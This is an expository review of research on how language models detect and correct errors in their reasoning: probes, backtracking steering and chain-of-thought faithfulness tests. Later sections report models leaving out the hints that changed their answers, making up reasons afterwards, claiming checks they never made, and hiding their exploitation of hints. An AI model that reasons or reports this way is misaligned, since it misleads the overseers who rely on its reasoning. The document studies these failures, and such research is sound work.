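In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained language models from scratch on computer-generated word problems, using only correct solutions. Each step of a solution names a quantity, such as the number of film studios at a school, and then computes it. The models' most common mistake was naming a quantity before they had worked out the numbers it depends on. The researchers trained a probe to detect, just after the model named a quantity, whether it could be computed yet.

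The probe was right 99% of the time over all possible quantities, but when the model had just named a wrong one, it detected the problem only about 60% of the time. A drop like this is expected because the model tends to name a quantity that it represents as ready, so its mistakes come largely from cases where that representation is wrong.

The 60% still means that the model often registers a mistake moments after making it. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model has to process many quantities at once before it writes a name, and can process one of them properly only after writing its name, which it then can't erase.

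They also tried using the signal to correct the model's reasoning. Whenever the probe flagged a sentence as mistaken, the system deleted it and had the model write another, up to ten times per solution. On one set of hard problems, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%, while a perfect detector helped much more.

One possible reason is that repeated attempts let through the mistakes the probe can't see. Suppose a model gets a hard step wrong 90% of the time, and the probe catches 60% of those mistakes. Of every 100 attempts, 10 are right, 54 are wrong and rejected, and 36 are wrong and accepted. If the model keeps trying until the probe accepts a step, that step is still wrong 36 times out of 46, or 78% of the time. (Training a model on solutions that contain mistakes and corrections worked far better than retrying.)

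In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar signal in reasoning models. They split each chain of thought at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", so that each piece ended in an answer, and had another model mark these answers right or wrong. They then trained probes to predict the marks from the hidden state at the end of each piece.

The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's output. The scores are AUROCs, so guessing would score 0.5. MATH is a set of competition problems, and KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

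| Probe trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did better, scoring above 0.9 on AIME. Probes trained on either of the two easier sets of mathematics problems work well on the other, but probes trained on mathematics work poorly on logic, so they probably don't detect a single general signal of correctness.

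Most of these scores are much higher than the 0.50 to 0.56 that Theron found for the confidence that models stated after each step. The gap could be explained by hidden states encoding uncertainty that the stated percentages leave out, but the tests also differed in other ways. Theron compared steps at the same position and used only problems that a model sometimes solved. Zhang and colleagues pooled answers from different problems, so a probe could score well just by detecting which problems were hard.

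Their results on timing make this more likely. For the Llama model on MATH, a probe predicted whether the next answer would be right with about 79% accuracy at best, and with about 65% accuracy when the model was only a tenth of the way to that answer. A probe can't detect a slip the model hasn't made yet, so at that stage it must be detecting something else, such as how hard the problem is or how promising the approach is.

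### Why a readable signal may go unused

A probe is a measuring tool that researchers add to a network from outside and train on labeled examples. It may detect a pattern that no later part of the network uses.

Zhang and colleagues argue that models underuse their information about correctness. When they stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence in an answer was high enough, they saved 24% of the tokens without losing accuracy. This shows that the models kept going longer than they needed to, but not that they ignored signs of error, because stopping after a right answer and going back after a wrong one are different uses of the signal. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues propose using a probe to help choose the best of several candidate steps. In both methods, the system around the model acts on the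 probe's reading.

To find out whether the model itself uses a pattern, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes. Most such experiments have been on backtracking.

### What comes before "wait"

Backtracking, where a model revises an earlier step, is partly predictable from its hidden states. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* found such revisions in 3–10% of the pieces of a chain of thought, often close together. Probes of hidden states predicted them better than features of the text did. At best, the probes caught 47% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the other pieces.

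In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) examined which parts of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model's hidden state affect the probability of "wait". They broke the hidden states down into 32,768 recurring patterns, or *features*, and estimated how much each one raised or lowered that probability just before the model wrote the word. They then kept the 50 features that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most.

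Strengthening the features that promote "wait" often just made the model repeat the word. Strengthening the ones that suppress it made the model return to its first approach, write that it didn't know, or wrap up and give an answer, depending on the feature. So where a model might write "wait", it may instead change course in one of several other ways, and counting "waits" misses these.

These continuations all came from one problem, about three primes that add up to 100. In a small check on 100 MATH-500 problems, the researchers strengthened four features, one at a time, for the first 100 tokens. Accuracy was 81% without steering, 79–84% with three of the features, and 61% with the fourth. Steering made the typical response 21–45% longer. More reconsidering therefore didn't clearly improve accuracy, and in one case it reduced it.

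Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found that one cause of backtracking is already present before the training that produces the behavior. They ran this Llama model's reasoning traces through its *base model*, the version before it was trained to reason at length. They then computed the average difference between the base model's hidden states at tokens shortly before a backtrack and at other tokens. The most effective tokens were 8 to 13 places before the backtrack, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

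Adding this pattern to the reasoning model's hidden states made it backtrack much more. Asked for the largest prime factor of 1011, the strongly steered model wrote that it was getting confused and kept interrupting itself about whether 1011 was prime. Adding the same pattern to the base model produced no backtracking. Training apparently taught the reasoning model to respond in a new way to something the base model already represented.

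It is unclear what the pattern represents. It seems to be more abstract than the word "wait", because it doesn't directly raise that word's probability. The pattern can cause backtracking but is a poor detector of it, because it is present through much of the text and Ward and colleagues found that either can occur without the other. They suggest that the pattern is one of several cues that act together. They tested only one reasoning model.

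### Confidence as a trigger

Two later studies connect backtracking to confidence. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked inside Qwen3-8B for a signal of whether its current approach is likely to succeed. They used written conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and learns after each attempt whether it succeeded. They took a paragraph written after the assistant had found the rule and compared hidden states before and after the point where the text satisfies it. The difference gave them a direction, the *value axis*.

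This axis was learned from a guessing game, but it also affects backtracking in mathematics. On AIME problems, the model's position on this axis dropped sharply just before the model backtracked. Pushing the hidden states towards high value made backtracking rarer, and pushing them towards low value made it more common.

The axis is a less reliable guide to actual mistakes. When Jiang and colleagues compared working programs with altered versions, the axis separated buggy programs from their originals less well than it separated programs whose variable names had been shortened to single letters, a change that makes a program harder to read but not wrong. Training can also move the axis for reasons unrelated to mistakes. After the researchers trained models to prefer a particular word, using that word in a program made the models write fewer explanatory comments, much as steering towards high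 value did.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three 32-billion-parameter models. Wherever a reasoning trace proposed an answer, they had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and they computed the average difference in hidden states between high and low ratings. Subtracting this difference at proposed answers to lower confidence raised the probability of a next word like "Wait" or "But" by 36 to 42 percentage points, and adding it to raise confidence reduced that probability by 22 to 34 points.

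This worked about as well as a pattern taken from backtracking itself, but the backtracking pattern had little effect on the confidence ratings. That asymmetry suggests that confidence affects the decision to backtrack and is distinct from it. But models also stop for other reasons. In some traces, the model finally remarked on how much time it had spent and settled for the answer it had.

If low confidence is a main trigger for self-correction, a confident mistake will usually go uncorrected. Theron's models were still highly confident at their first wrong step. They weren't trained to reason, but if a reasoning model wrote 96 with similar confidence, little would prompt it to write "wait".

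### Is backtracking decorative?

*Backtracking is Decorative* (2026) uses the same kind of intervention to reach a stronger conclusion, that backtracking isn't part of how reinforcement learning improves reasoning. The study locates an internal signal that drives the decision to backtrack, which the model makes before it writes "Wait" or "Actually". Removing the signal roughly halved the rate of backtracking and left accuracy unchanged, in several model families and on both mathematical and other reasoning.

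The result shows that these models can do without about half of their backtracking, but it is weaker evidence about the other half. Suppose a model backtracks 1,000 times over 1,000 problems, and 50 of these backtracks correct an answer that would otherwise be wrong. Removing 500 at random would lose about 25 corrections and lower accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. If the 500 were mostly false alarms, accuracy would hardly change, and the remaining 500 would include nearly all the corrections. To show that backtracking as a whole serves no function, researchers would have to remove the rest as well, or check how often the removed and remaining backtracks followed real mistakes.

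Backtracks also range from rechecking a single calculation to abandoning a whole approach, as Rezazadeh and Davoodi describe, so a method that halves the total could remove mainly the minor ones. The model might also make the same corrections without announcing them, as in the silent recoveries from planted errors. Or the wrong answers it no longer corrects might be offset by right answers it no longer changes to wrong ones.

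A real loss could also be too small to notice. Kang and colleagues found that everything Qwen3-8B wrote after its first answer added only 3.8 points, so losing half of that gain would lower the score by about two points. Blocking words of doubt more broadly did lower performance in two models that Kim and colleagues tested.

The steering experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that the value of backtracking depends on when it happens. In 84–89% of the traces they collected, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but did so about five to nine times on average. Raising the model's confidence after a proposal other than the last shortened the rest of the trace by an average of 1,323 tokens with little loss of accuracy, so most of that backtracking was evidently unnecessary.

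Raising confidence from the first token was riskier. It shortened responses by 8–20%, but average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points, and the Olmo model's score on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model became overconfident at early steps where backtracking would have helped. When they waited 5,000 tokens before steering, Olmo scored 79.2%. The evidence is thin, though, because the five-point drop is six attempts out of 120. The model trained on R1's output scored lower with the delay than without it.

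*Latent reasoning models*, which work through a problem in their hidden states without writing out the steps, provide evidence that revision can be useful even when it is unwritten. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which of several answers such a model favoured at each internal step. In 32% of cases, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps and later switched to another that it kept. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the rest. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, as one would expect if the model were rejecting a superficial match. However, the accuracy comparison is between different questions, so it has the same weakness as the comparisons of written backtracking.

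*Backtracking is Decorative* itself contains evidence of monitoring. The study traced one model's decision to backtrack to four parts, one of which evaluates whether the reasoning is on a correct path. The base model already has this evaluator. Reinforcement learning adds a gate that combines the evaluator's output with another signal to control when the model backtracks. If this account is right, the visible "wait" depends on an internal judgment of the reasoning, even where acting on that judgment doesn't improve the answer.

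### When the answer is settled before the reasoning ends

A model could also express doubt in its written reasoning after it has already settled on an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on R1 and GPT-OSS-120B in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained probes to predict the model's final choice among four options from its hidden states so far. They also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately, and they had another language model guess the answer from the written text alone. The probes predict the model's choice whether it is right or wrong, so they measure which answer the model is inclined to give, not whether it has made a mistake.

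How early the probes could predict the final answer depended heavily on the difficulty of the questions. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probes could often predict it almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, R1's probes and the reader of its text both started near chance and improved together. GPT-OSS showed the same contrast, but less strongly. Smaller models trained on R1's output also settled on an answer later on the recall questions, presumably because the questions were harder for them.

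In one example, the question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe assigned over 90% confidence to R1's final answer before the reasoning began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another example, about the output of a line of Python, the probe predicted option B until the 38th step. At that step, R1 identified a difference between two versions of Python, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to a different answer.

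The researchers then looked at turning points in R1's answers to the recall questions. They called a trace highly confident if the probe gave one answer at least 90% probability throughout, as it did in 215 of 522 traces.

| Turning points per 1,000 steps | Highly confident traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 15 | 33 |
| Sudden realisation | 4 | 9 |
| Backtracking | 1 | 3 |
| All | 20 | 45 |

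Turning points were therefore about twice as common when the model was less certain. The paper's abstract says they occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts of belief, but a rate of 20 against 45 is far from that. If traces in both groups were equally long, about 24% of all turning points would fall in traces where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout. The confident traces may well be shorter, which would reduce that share.

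The turning points also didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large change as in other stretches on the recall questions, but not on the science questions. In GPT-OSS, turning points tended to come before the changes, possibly because writing the doubt helped cause them. These patterns also depended on how the researchers defined a large change and how many steps they allowed. So a "wait" is some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question, but weak evidence that it changed its mind at that moment.

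According to the post that accompanies Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, it can make sense for a model to keep checking after settling on an answer if accuracy is all that counts. But Zhao, Sun and colleagues report that even self-verification steps can be decorative, with no apparent influence on what follows, and that steering can make a model rely more or less on a given step.

### Recognising an unintended word

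Speakers catch some slips by comparing what they said with what they meant to say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Lindsey (2025) of Anthropic, tested whether Claude models can do something similar. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", in a model's response and then asked the model whether it had said the word on purpose or by accident. The models typically called it an accident.

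The models could have reached this answer by rereading the conversation and seeing that "bread" didn't fit. To test whether they relied on more than the text, Lindsey added the pattern for "bread" to the hidden states before the word. Claude Opus 4.1 then tended to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the word, while the model was reading the question, had no similar effect. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in many other Claude models.

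Lindsey concludes that the model uses its earlier hidden states to judge whether it produced a word. The added pattern may instead have made the earlier text seem to be about bread, so that the word fitted. Either way, the judgment depends on something that isn't in the visible text, which Levelt's account of listening to one's own speech doesn't require.

The word in this test was obviously out of place. Napa and colleagues found that reasoning models could barely tell whether someone had edited their chains, but those edits included paraphrases, which are much harder to spot. Checking against earlier intentions would also help little with natural errors, because if the model itself miscalculates and gets 96, then 96 is what it intended to write.

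### Words the model is ready to say

A probe shows that information is present, but not whether the model could put it into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) examined this question in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dehaene and colleagues explain in their commentary that the method measures the average effect, across many contexts, of a pattern in the hidden states on the words the model later produces. The patterns it identifies correspond to words the model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them. Gurnee and colleagues call the collection of these patterns the *J-space*.

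The model uses these patterns in its reasoning. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model was reading a Spanish text, it named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it still continued the text in Spanish. Routine next-word prediction seems to bypass the J-space, while the model uses it to answer explicit questions.

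Some of the J-space's contents look like monitoring. When the model read made-up search results, words such as "fake" and "fraud" appeared there even when the response didn't mention them. Gurnee and colleagues also found words of failure, such as "damn", after the model had broken an instruction. This reaction is closer to error detection than anything a confidence rating reveals, because it concerns something the model has just done. But it comes after the breach, and being ready to say such a word doesn't mean the model will stop or correct its mistake.

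Dehaene and colleagues regard such cases as early signs of self-monitoring and note that the base model seems to have a J-space but not these signs. That appears to conflict with *Backtracking is Decorative*, which found an evaluator of correctness in a base model. Both could be true if a base model detects whether reasoning is going well, as it might for any author's text, and learns only in later training to treat the text as its own and act on what it detects.

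## Whether written corrections show what changed the answer

A model that writes "Wait, 96 + 58 is 154" and then changes its answer from 48 to 43 seems to explain the change. Its reasoning is *faithful* if the check led to the new answer. Many researchers assume that written reasoning is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) estimates that about a fifth of recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. To test faithfulness, researchers change something that may have influenced the answer and see how the answer and the written reasoning change. Reasoning models report such influences more often than older models, but they still omit many. They are especially likely to omit some that matter when a model revises an answer.

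### Hints the reasoning leaves out

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test in 2023. They added something to the prompt that pushed the model towards a particular answer, then checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the addition. Older models such as GPT-3.5 changed their answers but gave other reasons for them.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked reasoning models each multiple-choice question twice, once normally and once with a hint, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switched to the suggested option, another model judged whether the reasoning described the hint as the cause of the switch, and merely repeating the hint didn't count.

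Alibaba's QwQ was asked which culture people once called the temple-mound builders. Without a hint, it correctly chose the Mississippian. The hint was that a professor had chosen the Hohokam. With it, a response that passed the test said that the Mississippian seemed the best fit but that it should respect the professor's choice. A response that failed only claimed that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders.

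The table shows how often the models' responses mentioned the influence of five kinds of hint. The last column gives the best result from any model without trained reasoning.

| Hint | QwQ | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
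| A wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

The last two rows are the closest to self-correction, because in both the model reconsiders an earlier answer. When a user's doubt made a model change its answer, the reasoning almost never gave the doubt as the cause. A reader could easily conclude that the model had found a mistake by itself.

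Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found lower rates than Chua and Evans. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that changed its answer, and R1 acknowledged 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open reasoning models, which acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where it changed their answer. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size.

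R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8% in this study, almost twice its rate in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, and DeepSeek may have updated the model, any of which could help explain the difference. The judging method alone can change the result a great deal. Young's main judge found that models acknowledged the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, while a method that began with a keyword search gave 97.3%. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the hint was worded and what counted as acknowledging it.

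According to the main judge, the models were least likely to acknowledge the influence of a hint about an answer they had supposedly chosen in an earlier conversation. They acknowledged this hint 35.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a hint that presented the answer as stolen from a database.

Young also searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for keywords. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but an answer may also leave it out because it is short. In either case, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

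### Incomplete accounts and false ones

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Any explanation in words leaves out much of the network's computation, so an omission may only mean that the explanation is incomplete. To test this, they drew many responses to each hinted question from three small models. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was close to 90% for a Gemma model but below 50% for two Llama models.

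That 90% comes from drawing 16 responses, but a user normally sees one. If every response had a 13.4% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 90% of the time, while a single response would leave it out 87% of the time. Drawing more responses barely helped with black squares or hints in the question's metadata.

Their other evidence is stronger. They took reasoning that didn't mention the hint and replaced it with three dots, and in many of their tests the answer changed in more than 20% of cases. In those cases, the reasoning affected the answer even though it left out the hint. In the Hohokam response, for instance, the professor's opinion may have led the model to make a false claim about the temple-mound builders, and that claim may then have led to the answer. If so, reading the claim would show what the answer was based on, but not why the model made the claim.

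### Asking a model why its answer changed

If the real influence is in the reasoning, a model could in principle report it when asked. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this with requests such as one for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, more than 99% of the lists included the expected item, in this case Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave Einstein out and a reason that was either plausible (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name) or extreme (hatred of humans). Finally, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him.

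| Model | Kept the item, plausible reason | Admitted the plausible reason | Kept the item, extreme reason | Admitted the extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 43.6% | 35.3% | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 70.9% | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 14.2% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Models that didn't admit the inserted reason made up others, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. R1's rates may be too low, because Hao and colleagues report asking the question after every response, including those that had kept the item. If R1 admitted the plausible reason only for the 56.4% of lists that left the item out, it did so for about 63% of those lists. Correcting for this changes Qwen3-8B's rates little, because it rarely kept the item.

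A model might have some grounds for disowning a sentence it didn't write, but that wouldn't make its invented reasons true. A model's later explanation of why it changed an answer is therefore weaker evidence than the reasoning it wrote before the change.

### Cutting short or altering the reasoning

The other standard test changes the reasoning instead of the prompt. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's chain of thought off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If the model already gave the answer it reached with the full chain, the remaining sentences hadn't affected the result. In another version, they put a mistake into one sentence and had the model continue from there. The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, mostly at school level,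 and more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems.

Cutting a model's written working short tests whether the answer depends on the text, which is different from whether the text is true. In a discussion of *Inference-Time-Compute*, an early note on Chua and Evans's experiments, one of its authors gives the example of 10 + 10. A model can solve this without written working, so cutting the working short won't change the answer, even if the working describes the calculation accurately.

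The version with planted mistakes also gives a model the same score whether it notices the mistake, corrects it openly and returns to its original answer, or ignores its reasoning altogether.

### Unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions

Hints and planted mistakes are artificial, so researchers have also looked for unfaithful reasoning under ordinary prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* uses 4,834 pairs of questions in which one correct answer must be Yes and the other No. In one pair, the first question is whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and the second is whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered No to both. Its reasoning for the first question compared the hemispheres, but its reasoning for the second was that "south of" had no meaningful sense for places so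 far apart.

A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model did much worse on one question than on the other, and its errors matched its general leaning towards Yes or No on such questions. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs, R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04%, or two pairs. Reversing a question might also have made a model recall different facts, but this can't explain the median of 18% of unfaithful pairs in which the models used the same facts and changed only the argument.

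The same study found models reporting checks they had not made. In one problem, models had to find every positive whole number n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one combination of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. Its answer was right, but its text contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid.

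Silent corrections were much rarer without planted errors. In five models without trained reasoning, the researchers flagged silent corrections in at most 0.12% of correct GSM8K solutions and 2.07% of correct MATH solutions. GPT-4o, for example, wrote y = 2 × y for the number of bananas in a basket, then used the correct value, 140, without comment. The evidence that the models had memorised these questions is weak, because the study's examples of memorisation come from a different competition. The true rate may be even lower, since some of the flagged errors were only loose wording that no later step used.

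*Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds cases from experiments that test which changes to a prompt alter the response. In some cases, the chain of thought gave the wrong cause, and in others it left out an important part of the decision.

Reasoning can also stay almost the same when the answer reverses. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested eight models with documents containing false claims. Sometimes the user presented the document as a source, and sometimes the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases, the same model gave opposite answers under the two instructions. The reasoning for these opposite answers had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the answers agreed and 0.140 for unrelated questions.

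For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice described Tsutomu Seki as an astronomer who had discovered a comet and taught guitar. One time it allowed that another man of that name might be a politician, and the other time it rejected the idea. A single sentence made the difference, so the fact that the two texts are very similar doesn't prove that the reasoning was unfaithful. It does mean that most of the text reveals little about why the answer changed.

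### Checks that do not affect the answer

Even a correct check may have no influence on the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the influence of each step by slightly changing the numbers in it and making the model answer at that point. They recorded how much this changed the model's confidence in its original answer, both when the earlier steps were intact and when the numbers in those steps were altered too. A step's score is

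score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose that changing a check lowers the model's confidence from 99% to 98% when the earlier working is intact, and from 60% to 20% when it is altered. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.01 + 0.40) = 0.205. The check adds almost nothing when the working is right but is valuable when it is wrong.

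Zhao and colleagues call a step *decorative* if its score is at most 0.005, an average change of half a percentage point. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% from Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% from the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In some cases, a correct self-check followed wrong numbers, but the model still gave the wrong answer. Steering the model to rely on the check fixed up to about 51% of these cases, so in those the model could have used the check but didn't.

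The method may underestimate how much checks affect answers in normal use, because the model had to answer immediately after the check and had no chance to notice and resolve the contradiction with the altered working. The results show that a model can write a correct check and ignore it, but not how often this happens when the model can keep reasoning.

### Whether later steps and answers follow the draft

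Text that announces a revision seems to influence the answer more than an ordinary step does. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) inserted misleading steps into models' reasoning drafts on multiple-choice questions. One kind of step restated the options with the labels shifted, so that A became B. They counted the result as faithful if the model explicitly corrected the step and kept its conclusion, or if it adopted the new labels and changed its conclusion to match. They counted it as unfaithful if the model ignored the change without saying so.

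On the difficult science questions of GPQA, QwQ's result was faithful 40% of the time when the shifted labels came in an ordinary step, and 69% when they came in a backtracking step. All six models gave faithful results more often with backtracking steps, both on GPQA and on a set of factual questions. But even with backtracking steps, 31–60% of the GPQA results were unfaithful, depending on the model.

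Xiong and colleagues also altered the conclusion of the draft, but the models often reasoned further when writing the final answer and departed from the altered conclusion. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) found that answers followed the reasoning more closely on questions about supplied documents, where they depended mainly on its last line. When researchers replaced the correct answer in the reasoning with a wrong name, models copied the wrong name in roughly 40–64% of cases. This may be because a model that only has to give a name can copy it from the reasoning, whereas writing out an explanation gives the model a chance to redo the reasoning, as in the silent recoveries from planted errors.

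### When the task is too hard to solve without writing

These results come partly from questions that models can answer without much written reasoning. On harder problems, the text should be more informative because the model has to write down its intermediate results. Lanham and colleagues found early evidence for this with addition. Answers depended more on the written reasoning for long sums than for short ones, and larger models depended on it less, since they could do more without it.

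Jia and Mu (2026) tested the idea on a larger scale in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, and had it continue. In the table, MMLU is a set of exam questions on many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test | Usual accuracy | Recovered silently | Recovered openly | Error reached the answer |
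|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The errors on GSM8K were numerical and the others were verbal, so the kind of error could have produced the pattern. Jia and Mu therefore tested the opposite combinations. Verbal errors on GSM8K reached the answer only 6.5% of the time, compared with 64.5% for numerical errors in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic problems, so difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error. The pattern also appeared in a Llama model. In a small model trained on R1's output, fewer errors reached the answer and difficulty had less effect.

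The split between silent and open recoveries is much less reliable. When Jia and Mu reworded the instructions for the model that sorted the results, the share of recoveries it labelled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators, who nearly always agreed, judged many of the recoveries the model had labelled open to be silent. The 36.3% for MMLU is therefore probably too high.

A model that depends more on its written reasoning is also more likely to carry errors from that reasoning into its answer. Errors that reached the answer are evidence that the model was using the text, but the model also failed to correct them. On GSM8K, the model nearly always recovered from errors, but its text rarely showed how.

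*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that a model can also need its written reasoning and still leave something important out of it. If a hint in the prompt gives the answer to a hard problem, the model no longer has to work it out, so there is no reason to expect the text to reveal where the answer came from. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that models taught by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

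### Useful corrections and truthful ones

A correction is useful if it makes the answer right, and truthful if the text gives the real reason for the change. QwQ's response about the temple-mound builders was truthful but not useful, because it openly deferred to the professor and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

An unacknowledged hint may be harder to spot when it helps, because a right answer gives the reader little reason to question the model's explanation. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles with hints. R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A reader would therefore usually have credited R1's own reasoning when a hint had helped.

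The same could happen in the pencil problem if the prompt accidentally included the answer, 43. Suppose the model first gets 48, then writes "Wait, I made a borrowing error: 144 − 58 is 86, so the answer is 43." The error was real and the new calculation is correct, but if the model rechecked its work only because 48 didn't match the 43 in the prompt, the text leaves out what caused the correction. An experimenter could test this by removing the 43 from the prompt and running the problem many times from the point where the model had written 48. If the model corrected itself much less often than it did with the 43 present, the leaked answer had been causing the correction.

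## Training models to correct themselves

Most methods for teaching language models to correct themselves reward useful corrections, whether or not they are truthful. Trained models fix more of their mistakes and change fewer right answers to wrong ones. It is harder to tell whether they get better at noticing mistakes, because the same training usually also improves their first attempts.

### What ordinary text leaves out

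Writers usually delete the mistakes they notice, so published text rarely shows anyone catching one. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search 200,000 documents of mathematical text for checking and backtracking, and found that both were infrequent even there. Tsui found that self-correction was similarly infrequent in the example conversations that developers use to train assistants.

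In 2024, Ye and colleagues tested whether filling this gap would help. Before each sentence of their computer-generated solutions, they inserted, with a fixed probability, a mistake followed by a marker meaning "go back". Each mistake named a quantity that the solver couldn't compute yet. They trained models from scratch on these solutions. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so training data with mistakes included fewer problems.

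This training raised accuracy from 78% to as much as 95% on the hard problems where deleting flagged sentences and retrying had barely helped. Accuracy reached 95% when about half the steps in the training solutions had a mistake inserted. The hard problems took 23 operations to solve, while the training problems took at most 15.

Such training didn't seem to teach the models to make many mistakes. When the insertion probability was 20%, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. A correct step was still the most likely continuation, because no mistake came first 80% of the time and the mistakes were spread over many different quantities. Accuracy on the hard problems was about 92%. These averages don't show how much of the gain came from going back and how much from choosing better steps in the first place.

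A model trained only on flawless solutions needed very small changes to detect its errors, but similarly light retraining on solutions containing retracted mistakes didn't teach it to correct them. Retraining all its weights did, but took about as much computation as the original training. Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting errors is a separate skill from detecting them and from reasoning without errors. However, their problems allowed only one kind of mistake, which a model could retract with a single marker.

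### Why copying corrections fails

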